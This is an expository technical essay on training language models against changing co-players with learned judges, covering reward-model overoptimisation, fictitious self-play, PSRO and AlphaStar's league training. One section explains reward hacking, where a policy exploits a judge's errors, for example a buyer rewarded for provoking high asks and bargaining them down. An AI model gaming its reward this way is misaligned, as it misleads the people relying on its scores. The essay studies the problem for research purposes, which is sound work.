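# Opponent Populations and League Training When the Reward Is a Learned Judge

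## Changing co-players and learned judges

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces text, a scorer rates it, and the training algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In the simplest setup, the model works alone and writes one answer to one prompt. Developers increasingly train models with other agents instead, in negotiations, debates, contests and conversations with simulated customers. Any other agent in such an episode is a co-player, whether it acts as opponent, partner or user. The scorer is often a learned model too, called a judge, because no simple rule measures how well an agent argued or bargained. Some judges are reward models, which engineers fit to labelled comparisons of transcripts, and others are general-purpose language models prompted with grading instructions.

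A learned judge is most reliable on text that resembles its training data, but the text it scores changes as the models writing it are trained. When only one model is learning, that model causes all of the change, and researchers have measured the effects in some detail. Co-players that also learn change the text further, and the usual safeguard does not limit this additional change.

### A negotiation and its score

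Suppose two language models haggle over a beauty product with a list price of 70 dollars. The buyer can spend at most 56 dollars, the seller must cover its cost, and neither knows the other's limit. When the episode ends, with or without a deal, a reward model scores the transcript for how well the buyer did.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this product to compare a buyer before and after training. The untrained buyer offered 50 dollars, met a counter-offer of 60 and went straight to its ceiling of 56. The trained buyer opened at 10, moved to 25 and then to 30, called that its best offer, and got the deal. The experiment needed no judge. If $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the final price, the reward for a deal was

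$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

with zero for no deal and a penalty of −1 for an offer above budget. A reward that a rule, a game engine or an answer checker computes in this way is a verifiable reward. It does not go out of date, since the arithmetic for a price of 30 dollars is the same whatever tactics led there.

A rule-based checker can still be a poor reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such checkers cover outcomes and ignore how the model reached them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a rule whose bargaining component gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for making a deal at a loss. Training on it pushed the models towards closing deals, and they lost nearly all the extra surplus they had learned to capture in an earlier stage of imitation. There is usually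 no formula for qualities such as fairness or persuasiveness.

Judges fill that gap. In the negotiation scenarios of *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), a separate language model receives the scenario, one party's persona and goal, and the whole conversation, then rates from 0 to 10 how far that party achieved its goal. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) came closer to the case considered here. They had two copies of one model argue out moral dilemmas from opposed personas. One copy learned, and the other was a frozen copy of the policy at the current iteration, so it changed as the learner changed. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was an external model that stayed the same throughout training. It decided whether the two had agreed and graded the resolution from 0 to 5.

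### How a reward model learns and what optimisation does to it

To build a reward model for the haggling example, engineers collect pairs of transcripts and ask people which buyer did better. The standard assumption, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for single answers, is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each transcript $\tau$ in a scenario $x$ has a hidden score $R(x,\tau)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

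$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,\tau_1) - R(x,\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of one gives about 73 per cent and a gap of two about 88 per cent. The reward model $R_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Fitting means choosing $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,\tau_w) - R_\theta(x,\tau_l)\big)$$

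over the labelled pairs, where $\tau_w$ is the transcript that the labeller preferred and $\tau_l$ the other. The loss is small when the network puts the preferred transcript well ahead.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the buyer's policy, its rule for choosing what to say next, to raise the expected score. The usual objective subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The penalty is meant to keep the buyer close to the kind of play that labellers judged.

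Pushed hard enough, the score and the quality of the play come apart. The policy finds transcripts that the reward model overrates, and it gains score from the judge's errors without doing the task better, which is reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew the curve that later work starts from. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the small ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

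$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants. On this formula the peak comes at $\log d = \alpha/\beta' - 1$, and any further optimisation loses ground.

More labels help, but the benefit diminishes quickly. Gao and colleagues found almost no improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons and better gold scores with more data after that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the achievable gain as growing roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. When the number of labels is the limiting factor, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises that square root by about 3 per cent. Both results describe a single policy moving away from its starting point and don't account for changes in its co-players.

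### Two policies, two shifts

A negotiation transcript has two writers. Let $\pi$ be the buyer's policy and $\mu$ the seller's, let $b_t$ and $s_t$ be their messages in round $t$, and let $h_t$ be everything said before that round. If the buyer speaks first in each round, the probability of a transcript is

$$P_{\pi,\mu}(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(b_t \mid x_B, h_t)\; \mu(s_t \mid x_S, h_t, b_t),$$

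where $x_B$ and $x_S$ are what each side knows of the scenario, private limits included. The judge must score samples from this joint distribution, and a change in either factor alters it. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ produced the labelled transcripts, and training has since turned them into $\pi'$ and $\mu'$, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the total movement in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\pi',\mu'} \,\|\, P_{\pi,\mu}) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu' \,\|\, \mu).$$

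Each divergence in a sum compares the distributions over the next message, and the expectation is over transcripts from the new pair. The usual KL penalty on the buyer covers only the buyer's sum, so it is zero when the buyer is unchanged, however far the transcripts have drifted.

Liu and colleagues kept the seller's policy fixed while they trained the buyer for 60 iterations, and the buyer's style of play changed several times. Its opening offers fell steeply over the first 12 iterations. From iteration 12 to 20 it held out for prices that the seller refused, and deals became rare. Its opening offers then became more moderate. From iteration 30 it grew aggressive again, this time with longer and more persuasive conversations that closed about 90 per cent of feasible deals. The price formula scored every phase correctly, but a reward model fitted to transcripts from before training would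 have learned mainly from buyers that opened near their budget.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) shows how a seller's behaviour can shift during training. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers of four sizes to bargain over contracts with seven to ten terms and tested each against the same frozen buyers. Before training, the sellers named at least one term in their first message in between 0.4 and 26 per cent of episodes, depending on size. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the 12-billion-parameter seller did so in 77 per cent of episodes and the 31-billion-parameter seller in nearly all, and both proposed more than six terms at once. Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results, trained each seller only once, and do not claim that the opening causes the higher profits. The cause matters little for a judge, because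 the frozen buyers were now responding to a nearly complete draft contract instead of small talk.

This rule-based reward involved no learned judge, but a hypothetical version of the haggling example shows how one could go wrong. The buyer always offers either 30 or 34 dollars, then settles at the midpoint between its offer and the seller's first ask. During labelling, the seller always asks 60 dollars, and the labellers prefer lower prices. The reward model's only input is the discount, which is the first ask minus the final price. Later, the seller learns to ask 70 dollars in some episodes.

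| Seller's first ask | Buyer's offer | Final price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 60 | 34 | 47 | 13 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 70 | 34 | 52 | 18 |

In the transcripts with an ask of 60, a larger discount always means a lower price, and the reward model's rankings match every label. Once the seller starts asking 70, the same model ranks a purchase at 52 dollars above one at 45. It has become a stale judge, because its training data no longer resemble the play it must score. The buyer is still following its old habit, so this is not yet reward hacking. It will become reward hacking if the buyer trains on these scores, because the buyer will be rewarded for provoking high asks and then bargaining them down.

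Strong models already use a more extreme form of the tactic in the table. In a tournament among five models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, OpenAI's o3, as seller, opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of the others and still took 77 per cent of the available surplus. A judge that rewarded buyers for extracting concessions would have given its highest scores to the buyers o3 had exploited.

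### Why more labels from old play do not help

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means the inputs to a model change while the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays the same. Misspecification means no setting of the model's parameters reproduces that rule everywhere, so fitting the model can only produce the best compromise on the training inputs.

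Write $L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ for the expected preference loss on transcripts from the policy that supplied the labels and $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ for the loss on transcripts from the current policy. Let $\theta^{\circ}$ minimise the old loss and $\theta^{*}$ the new one. Then, simply because $\theta^{*}$ is the minimiser,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta^{\circ}) \geq L_{\text{new}}(\theta^{*}).$$

With unlimited labels on old play, the fitted parameters converge to $\theta^{\circ}$ and stay there. The policy then trains on a reward that is wrong for its current behaviour, and it may never reach the best policy with any amount of data or training. The table gives a small example if the reward is $\theta$ times the discount. Every comparison from the old seller favours a positive $\theta$, however many are collected. But when the seller mixes its asks evenly, four of the six possible pairs favour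 a negative $\theta$, and the best $\theta$ is negative.

Ackermann and colleagues consider distribution shift caused by changes in the learner's own policy, and they treat each episode as one prompt and one response. However, the inequality does not depend on what caused the shift, so it also holds when $\pi$ is fixed and $\mu$ changes.

It is less clear how much of real overoptimisation the account explains. The argument would not apply to a reward model flexible enough to match human judgement exactly and trained on unlimited labels, although with finite labels its scores for rare kinds of play would still be guesses. The inequality alone also does not determine how large the loss is. Ackermann and colleagues offer experimental support. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries in 62.9 per cent of cases after standard training and in 73.6 per cent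 when they reweighted the old labels towards the current policy, with no new labels. A large gold model judged the summaries, and part of the gain came from a change they also made to the KL penalty. Still, reweighting the old labels could hardly have helped if the original reward model had already been accurate on the new outputs.

A changing co-player can also break the assumption of covariate shift that the correct reward for a given transcript stays fixed. Suppose the seller says it cannot go below 45 dollars, and the buyer pays 45. If sellers say this only when it is true, the buyer got the lowest possible price, and the formula of Liu and colleagues gives a reward of 1. If sellers have learned to bluff and the real cost is 30, the reward for the same transcript is 11/26, or about 0.42. The buyer's own learning cannot cause this change, because the buyer never sees the seller's cost,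 so its policy, unlike the seller's, adds no information about that cost once the transcript is known. For a judge that sees only the conversation, a new seller can therefore change the correct reward for a transcript as well as how often the transcript occurs, and reweighting old labels does not correct for the change in reward.

### Fixed opponents and populations

One solution is to fix the co-player. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* uses a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, partly to keep the reward landscape stationary and partly to prevent two learners from adapting to each other until their play becomes degenerate. But the learner then gains experience against only one opponent. When Liu and colleagues moved their trained buyer from its practice seller to a stronger one, GPT-5.4, its reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. Most of that drop probably reflects the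 harder opponent, since the reward of an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer fell by a similar proportion. Tabacof and Joglekar report a clearer sign that a model can learn one partner's habits. A small seller trained at ten times the basic learning rate made most of its gains against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers.

Researchers who built game-playing agents had to deal with opponents that change and learners that over-adapt to one of them. They responded by training against a population, a stored set of policies usually made up of past checkpoints and specially trained agents. Fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and league training are all versions of this approach. In those games the rules decide who has won, whatever the style of play. When a learned judge decides the result instead, we need to establish whether these methods still help and how varied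 opponents affect the judge. Transcripts from many different sellers could make a reward model more reliable if labellers compare them, because its training data would then cover cases such as an ask of 70 dollars. If no new labels are added, the judge only has to score more play that its training data doesn't cover.

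## Fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles

Population methods have proofs for games whose rules decide the result, where researchers can replay the same two policies thousands of times and trust the average. The proofs depend on four definitions.

### Definitions

Let $\pi$ and $\mu$ be the policies of two players, with expected payoffs $R_1(\pi,\mu)$ and $R_2(\pi,\mu)$. The game is zero-sum if $R_1 + R_2 = 0$ for every pair of policies, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

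A best response to $\mu$ is a policy that earns player 1 as much as possible against it:

$$b_1(\mu) \in \arg\max_{\pi'} R_1(\pi',\mu).$$

Player 2's best response $b_2(\pi)$ is defined the same way, using $R_2$. If each policy is a best response to the other, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called such a pair an equilibrium point.

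Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, define it as

$$\delta(\pi,\mu) = R_1\big(b_1(\mu),\mu\big) + R_2\big(\pi,b_2(\pi)\big).$$

Because the current payoffs sum to zero, $\delta$ is the total the two players would gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept its strategy. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

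The payoff table covers a list of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. Its entry $U_{ij}$ is the average result of $\pi_i$ against $\pi_j$. A player may choose from the list at random with fixed probabilities $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$, and this mixture earns $\sum_i \sigma_i U_{ij}$ against $\pi_j$. Solving the table means finding equilibrium mixtures for players limited to the listed policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming does this in time polynomial in the size of the table.

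### Self-play in rock-paper-scissors

The payoff table for rock-paper-scissors, from the row player's side, is

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If both players always throw rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 2. In the only equilibrium, both throw each option a third of the time, so every reply earns zero on average and exploitability is zero.

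In its simplest form, self-play trains each new policy against the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each policy always beats its predecessor, so a researcher who tracked only that win rate would see steady success even though exploitability stayed at 2.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the failure to an implicit assumption behind self-play, that a policy which beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where every policy has a rating $f$ and the result depends only on the difference, $f(\pi)-f(\mu)$. It also holds in a game that follows the Elo system used in chess, where the rating difference sets the probability of winning. In these games, self-play has an advantage over practice against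 one fixed opponent, because a learner that already beats a weak opponent nearly every time gets almost no signal from further wins, whereas a copy of itself is always about as strong as it is.

### Fictitious play

George W. Brown proposed a remedy, fictitious play, in a 1949 RAND report and a 1951 paper. Each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of all the other's past moves, and each new move is included in that average from then on. In most textbooks both players move at once, but *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) points out that in Brown's version they took turns.

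In rock-paper-scissors the players still switch moves forever, but less and less often. Suppose both begin with rock, move simultaneously and keep their current move when another is equally good, so that their records are identical. The table shows the record each time the best response changes, and the average payoff that response would earn against it.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Its payoff |
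|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | Rock | 0.13 |

After the opening throw, the players repeat one move for 3 rounds, then another for 6, and the next runs last 9, 12 and 15 rounds. Because each run is only three rounds longer than the last, it shifts the overall proportions less and less. The payoff in the last column falls roughly as $\sqrt{2/(3t)}$ after $t$ rounds and takes about 6,600 rounds to reach 0.01. Exploitability is twice that payoff, because both players have the same record.

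Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whether the players move together or in turn. At any time the two records give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, the payoff that player 1 can secure with the best mixture, and Robinson showed that the gap between these bounds shrinks to zero. Her proof is by induction on the size of the table and divides the history into long stretches. If some row or column is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, which the induction already covers. If every row and column is a best response at some point in the stretch, no option can have fallen far behind the others, and this limits the gap directly.

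The theorem applies to the players' average strategies. A player's last move may be pure rock, which anyone can beat, so to benefit from the theorem the player has to sample from its whole history of moves.

### Fictitious self-play with learned policies

Robinson's table has a row for every complete plan of play. In a game with several moves, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations, so there are too many to list. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver kept Brown's procedure but replaced both of its operations with machine learning, and called the result fictitious self-play.

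Each player has two memories. The first holds games against the other players' average behaviour, and reinforcement learning on these games produces an approximate best response. The second holds the player's own actions, and supervised learning on them produces a policy that imitates the player's average past behaviour. The players generate new games by mixing their average policies with their latest best responses. They learn only from the games they play, so they don't need to be given the rules.

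The best responses are now approximate, and convergence puts a condition on the errors. Heinrich and colleagues rely on a generalised form of fictitious play due to Leslie and Collins, in which the weight $\alpha_k$ of each new response must shrink to zero, though slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. The shortfall $\epsilon_k$ of the learned response, compared with a true best response, must also shrink to zero. The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the average changes little from one iteration to the next. If a response fell short by $\epsilon$ before an update of weight $\alpha$, then afterwards it falls short by at most

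$$\epsilon + \alpha\,(\bar R - \epsilon),$$

where $\bar R$ is the range of possible payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a shortfall of 0.05 and a weight of 0.01, the new limit is about 0.07, so the learner only has to make up a small loss. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of computation per iteration is always enough.

They compared fictitious self-play with an exact version of fictitious play, which visits every state of the game at each iteration, on poker games small enough to calculate exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with a six-card deck, the exact version did clearly better. The larger game reproduced the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with realistic beliefs about the opponent's cards. There, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Sampling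 had concentrated the learning on situations likely to occur.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, good or bad, which is one reason it takes thousands of rounds to solve a game with three moves. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presents the double oracle algorithm, which instead chooses the weights by solving the game among the strategies found so far.

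Their problem was a robot that must cross a building while an adversary hides cameras in it. A table of every path and every camera placement would be enormous, but a standard path-planning algorithm quickly finds the robot's best path against any given mixture of placements. An algorithm that returns a best response is called an oracle. The procedure starts with one arbitrary strategy for each side and solves the resulting game. Each side then uses its oracle to find a best response to the other's current mixture and adds that response to its list of strategies, and the procedure solves the enlarged game.

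The two best responses also show how close the procedure is to finishing. Each earns the highest possible payoff against the other side's mixture, so their payoffs bound the value of the game from above and below. The gap between the bounds is the exploitability of the current mixtures. When neither oracle returns a new strategy, the bounds meet and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game, this must happen eventually, at the latest when every strategy has been added.

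In practice it usually happens much sooner. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible camera placements, double oracle needed 30 iterations and 18 seconds, while solving the full problem directly took 8,713 seconds. A shortage of memory explains part of the difference. On a smaller map with 32 placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the direct solution took 56.8.

### Policy-space response oracles

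Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put trained policies in the place of McMahan's paths and cameras, and reinforcement learning in the place of the oracle. The method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, is a loop:

1. Play every pair of policies in the population against each other and enter the average results in the payoff table.
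2. Solve the table for a mixture over the population.
3. Train a new policy against opponents sampled from that mixture until it is close to a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to the first step, playing only the pairs that are missing from the table.

The opponents stay frozen during the third step, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem in an unchanging environment. Any algorithm for such problems will work.

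Rock-paper-scissors takes three passes if the population starts with rock alone:

| Pass | Population | Mixture | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No reply gains | 0 |

The first pass has only one policy, rock, and training against it produces paper. Paper beats rock, so the solution of the second table is to play only paper, and training against that produces scissors. The solution of the third table is to play all three equally often. No policy earns more than zero against this mixture, so the loop stops.

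Exploitability did not fall until the last policy arrived. Stopping after two passes would leave a mixture that is optimal within the population but loses every game to scissors. The second pass also makes rock look useless, because paper beats it and it beats nothing in the table. If the loop discarded beaten policies at that point, it would cycle just as naive self-play does. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that a policy that seems dominated may always belong to a cycle the population has only partly discovered.

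Several older methods are PSRO with a different rule in the second step. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives naive self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Equilibrium weights can give a policy zero weight, so that the learner never trains against it. In the second pass, for example, the learner trains only against paper, not rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every member of the population a minimum probability of selection. How much the rule matters seems to depend on the game. When Balduzzi and colleagues compared rules on games where players divide limited resources between several contests, equal weights did about as well as equilibrium weights, and both did far better than self-play.

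Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit to a single training partner. In a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents in separate runs and then swapped the partners. On a small map, agents that had trained together averaged 30.4 points and agents from different runs averaged 20.0, a loss of 34 per cent. On a larger map, where agents saw less of their surroundings, the loss was 72 per cent. Training with a parallel approximation of PSRO cut the losses to 5.5 and 15 per cent, but slightly lowered scores with the original partner.

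Their results in Leduc poker were more mixed. They compared PSRO with the neural-network version of fictitious self-play from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first but then levelled off, and fictitious self-play reached a lower final exploitability. However, PSRO won more against fixed opponents with weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its policies had learned to recognise and exploit flaws, which kept them somewhat further from equilibrium.

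### Cycles and the size of the population

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, one policy is best against every opponent, so no population is needed at the end of training. In a purely cyclic game, every policy's wins against some opponents cancel its losses against others. The cyclic part makes a single test opponent uninformative, which *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives as one reason to keep a diverse population.

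The rank of the payoff table, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is a better measure of that diversity than the number of policies. A second copy of scissors adds a row and a column to the table, but the rank stays the same because the new row repeats an old one, and there is nothing new to learn from the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues call a policy redundant when it behaves like another policy or a mixture of others. A cycle of $n$ policies has rank $n-1$ if $n$ is odd and $n-2$ if it is even, so longer cycles require more policies that differ in whom they beat.

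*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) showed that extremely long cycles arise whenever players can exchange information before the result is settled. Suppose two players each announce a letter of the alphabet and then throw rock, paper or scissors. Each strategy can announce its own letter and have a list of which letters to beat and which to lose to. The intended winner throws rock and the intended loser throws scissors. Twenty-six such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of length 26. By the same argument, Tic-Tac-Toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of length at least $2^{1000}$. A contest held in conversation would presumably allow cycles of similar length, since the players can exchange so much information before it ends.

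These figures greatly overstate the population that training needs. The lettered strategies involve losing on purpose, and a player who ignores the letters and throws at random breaks even against every one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with few strategies at the very bottom, many in the middle, where most cycles occur, and few at the top, where skill decides nearly everything. They found this shape in the nine real games they examined.

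They also derived a population size from a simplified model of such games. In the model, strategies fall into layers, every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles exist only within a layer. At each step, the learner replaces one member of the population with a new strategy that beats all the current members. This process converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies. A smaller population might keep replacing strategies with others from the same layer, as naive self-play does with a population of one. Once the population contains every strategy in a layer, a new strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. If real games are close to this model, training that starts from skilled play can use fewer opponents, because the layers near the top contain fewer strategies.

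### Conditions for the guarantees

The strongest results require a two-player zero-sum game. There, an equilibrium mixture guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one the learner never met in training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the even mixture breaks even on average against any opponent. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may never converge, and Berger cites a three-by-three example that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Double oracle can still reach an equilibrium in these games, but there may be several equilibria, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained against one overfit to it. Haggling is not zero-sum, since both sides lose when they fail to reach a feasible deal.

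The table also takes more computation to fill as the number of players grows. A hundred policies in a symmetric two-player game form 4,950 different pairs, and each pair needs many games for a reliable average. With three players and a hundred policies each, the table has a million entries.

The trained best responses must also be close to the true ones. Suppose training always comes within $\epsilon$ of the true best response, and the loop stops when neither side's new policy improves on the current mixtures. Each player could then gain at most $\epsilon$, so exploitability is at most $2\epsilon$. If training is worse than its operators believe, stopping is only weak evidence that exploitability is low. For example, a learner that failed to discover scissors in the second pass would end the loop with everyone playing paper, even though every entry in the table would be correct.

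Such failures occur in practice. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PSRO on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and tested the results against 43 hand-written programs. Throwing at random is an equilibrium of this game and loses to nobody on average. The version with a neural-network oracle lost by an average of 423 points to the program that beat it most heavily. When a language model wrote the best responses as code and an evolutionary search refined them, the worst loss averaged 25 points. Both figures may understate exploitability, because an opponent outside those 43 programs might win by more.

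Finally, the payoffs must be exact, or at least exact on average. Errors in the payoffs affect both the mixture of opponents and what the new policy learns to do against them. When the rules of a game decide the result, the only error in the payoff table is sampling noise, which can be reduced by playing more games. Scoring more transcripts with a learned judge does not remove the judge's systematic errors.

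## League training and its results in games

League training extends these population methods to several learners at once, each with its own rule for choosing opponents. DeepMind developed it for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight across a map that each can only partly see. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and each action is chosen from roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game.

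### The agents in AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents. StarCraft players choose one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Exploiters are trained to beat a particular target and need not be strong in general. The main exploiters targeted the main agents, while the league exploiters targeted the whole population.

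| Role | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the population | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all stored players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their older copies while it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
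| League exploiter | 6 | All stored players | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

Every agent began as a policy trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. When an exploiter was reset, it returned to that policy. After 44 days of training, the league had created almost 900 players.

The resets keep the exploiters varied. An early all-out attack may beat the current main agents and lose to nearly everyone else. A freshly reset exploiter can find such a strategy quickly because the strategy doesn't have to work against other opponents. If the exploiter kept training from its last success, it would start each time from a strategy that the main agents were already learning to counter. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who practise particular strategies to expose a player's flaws.

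A reset exploiter starts out much weaker than its target and could lose every game without learning anything. So when a main exploiter's chance of winning is below 20 per cent, it plays about half its games against older copies of the main agents.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play samples all past players equally, so a strong learner spends many games on opponents it beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to the learner's results against them. If the learner is $A$ and the candidates form a set $\mathcal{C}$, the probability of playing $B$ is

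$$\frac{f\big(P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\big(P[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}.$$

The default weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, gives more games to the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on fewer of them. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, gives more games to opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters use it when they practise against older main agents, and struggling main agents use it too. With three candidates and $p = 2$, the shares of games are as follows.

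| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 55% |
| 20% | 33% | 72% | 35% |

The difference grows with the population. Suppose the learner wins 95 per cent of its games against 99 stored players and 10 per cent against one exploiter. Under equal weights, the learner plays the exploiter in one game in a hundred, and winning every one of those games would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$, it plays the exploiter in about 77 per cent of its games until its results against the exploiter improve.

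Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises the average. Fictitious play weights opponents equally, and double oracle weights them by the equilibrium of the payoff table. Prioritised sampling uses different weights from both, so their convergence arguments do not carry over directly, and the support for it is mainly experimental.

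### Strength and forgetting

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components in a simplified setting, with one map, one race on both sides and $10^{10}$ training steps. They measured strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they took the current agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training. The first comparison used main agents only.

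| How the main agent's opponents were chosen | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1273 | About 70% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | About 70% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best mix but forgot far more, so Elo alone would have given researchers almost no reason to keep a population. Self-play's minimum win rate against its own earlier copies averaged 46 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected of an agent that had stopped learning. The agent was therefore typically worse than even against at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play remembered how to beat old opponents but improved slowly. The mix combined self-play's speed with the better memory of the population methods.

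Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Vinyals and colleagues also scored populations by playing each one's equilibrium mixture against another's, so that a high score indicates a population that is hard to exploit. With the same additions, this score rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 per cent. The Elo gains may be somewhat inflated, because 40 of the test agents came from the early stages of a full league and 20 of those were league exploiters, so agents that had trained with exploiters had already met similar opponents.

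In the full league, almost all of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that make StarCraft difficult involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

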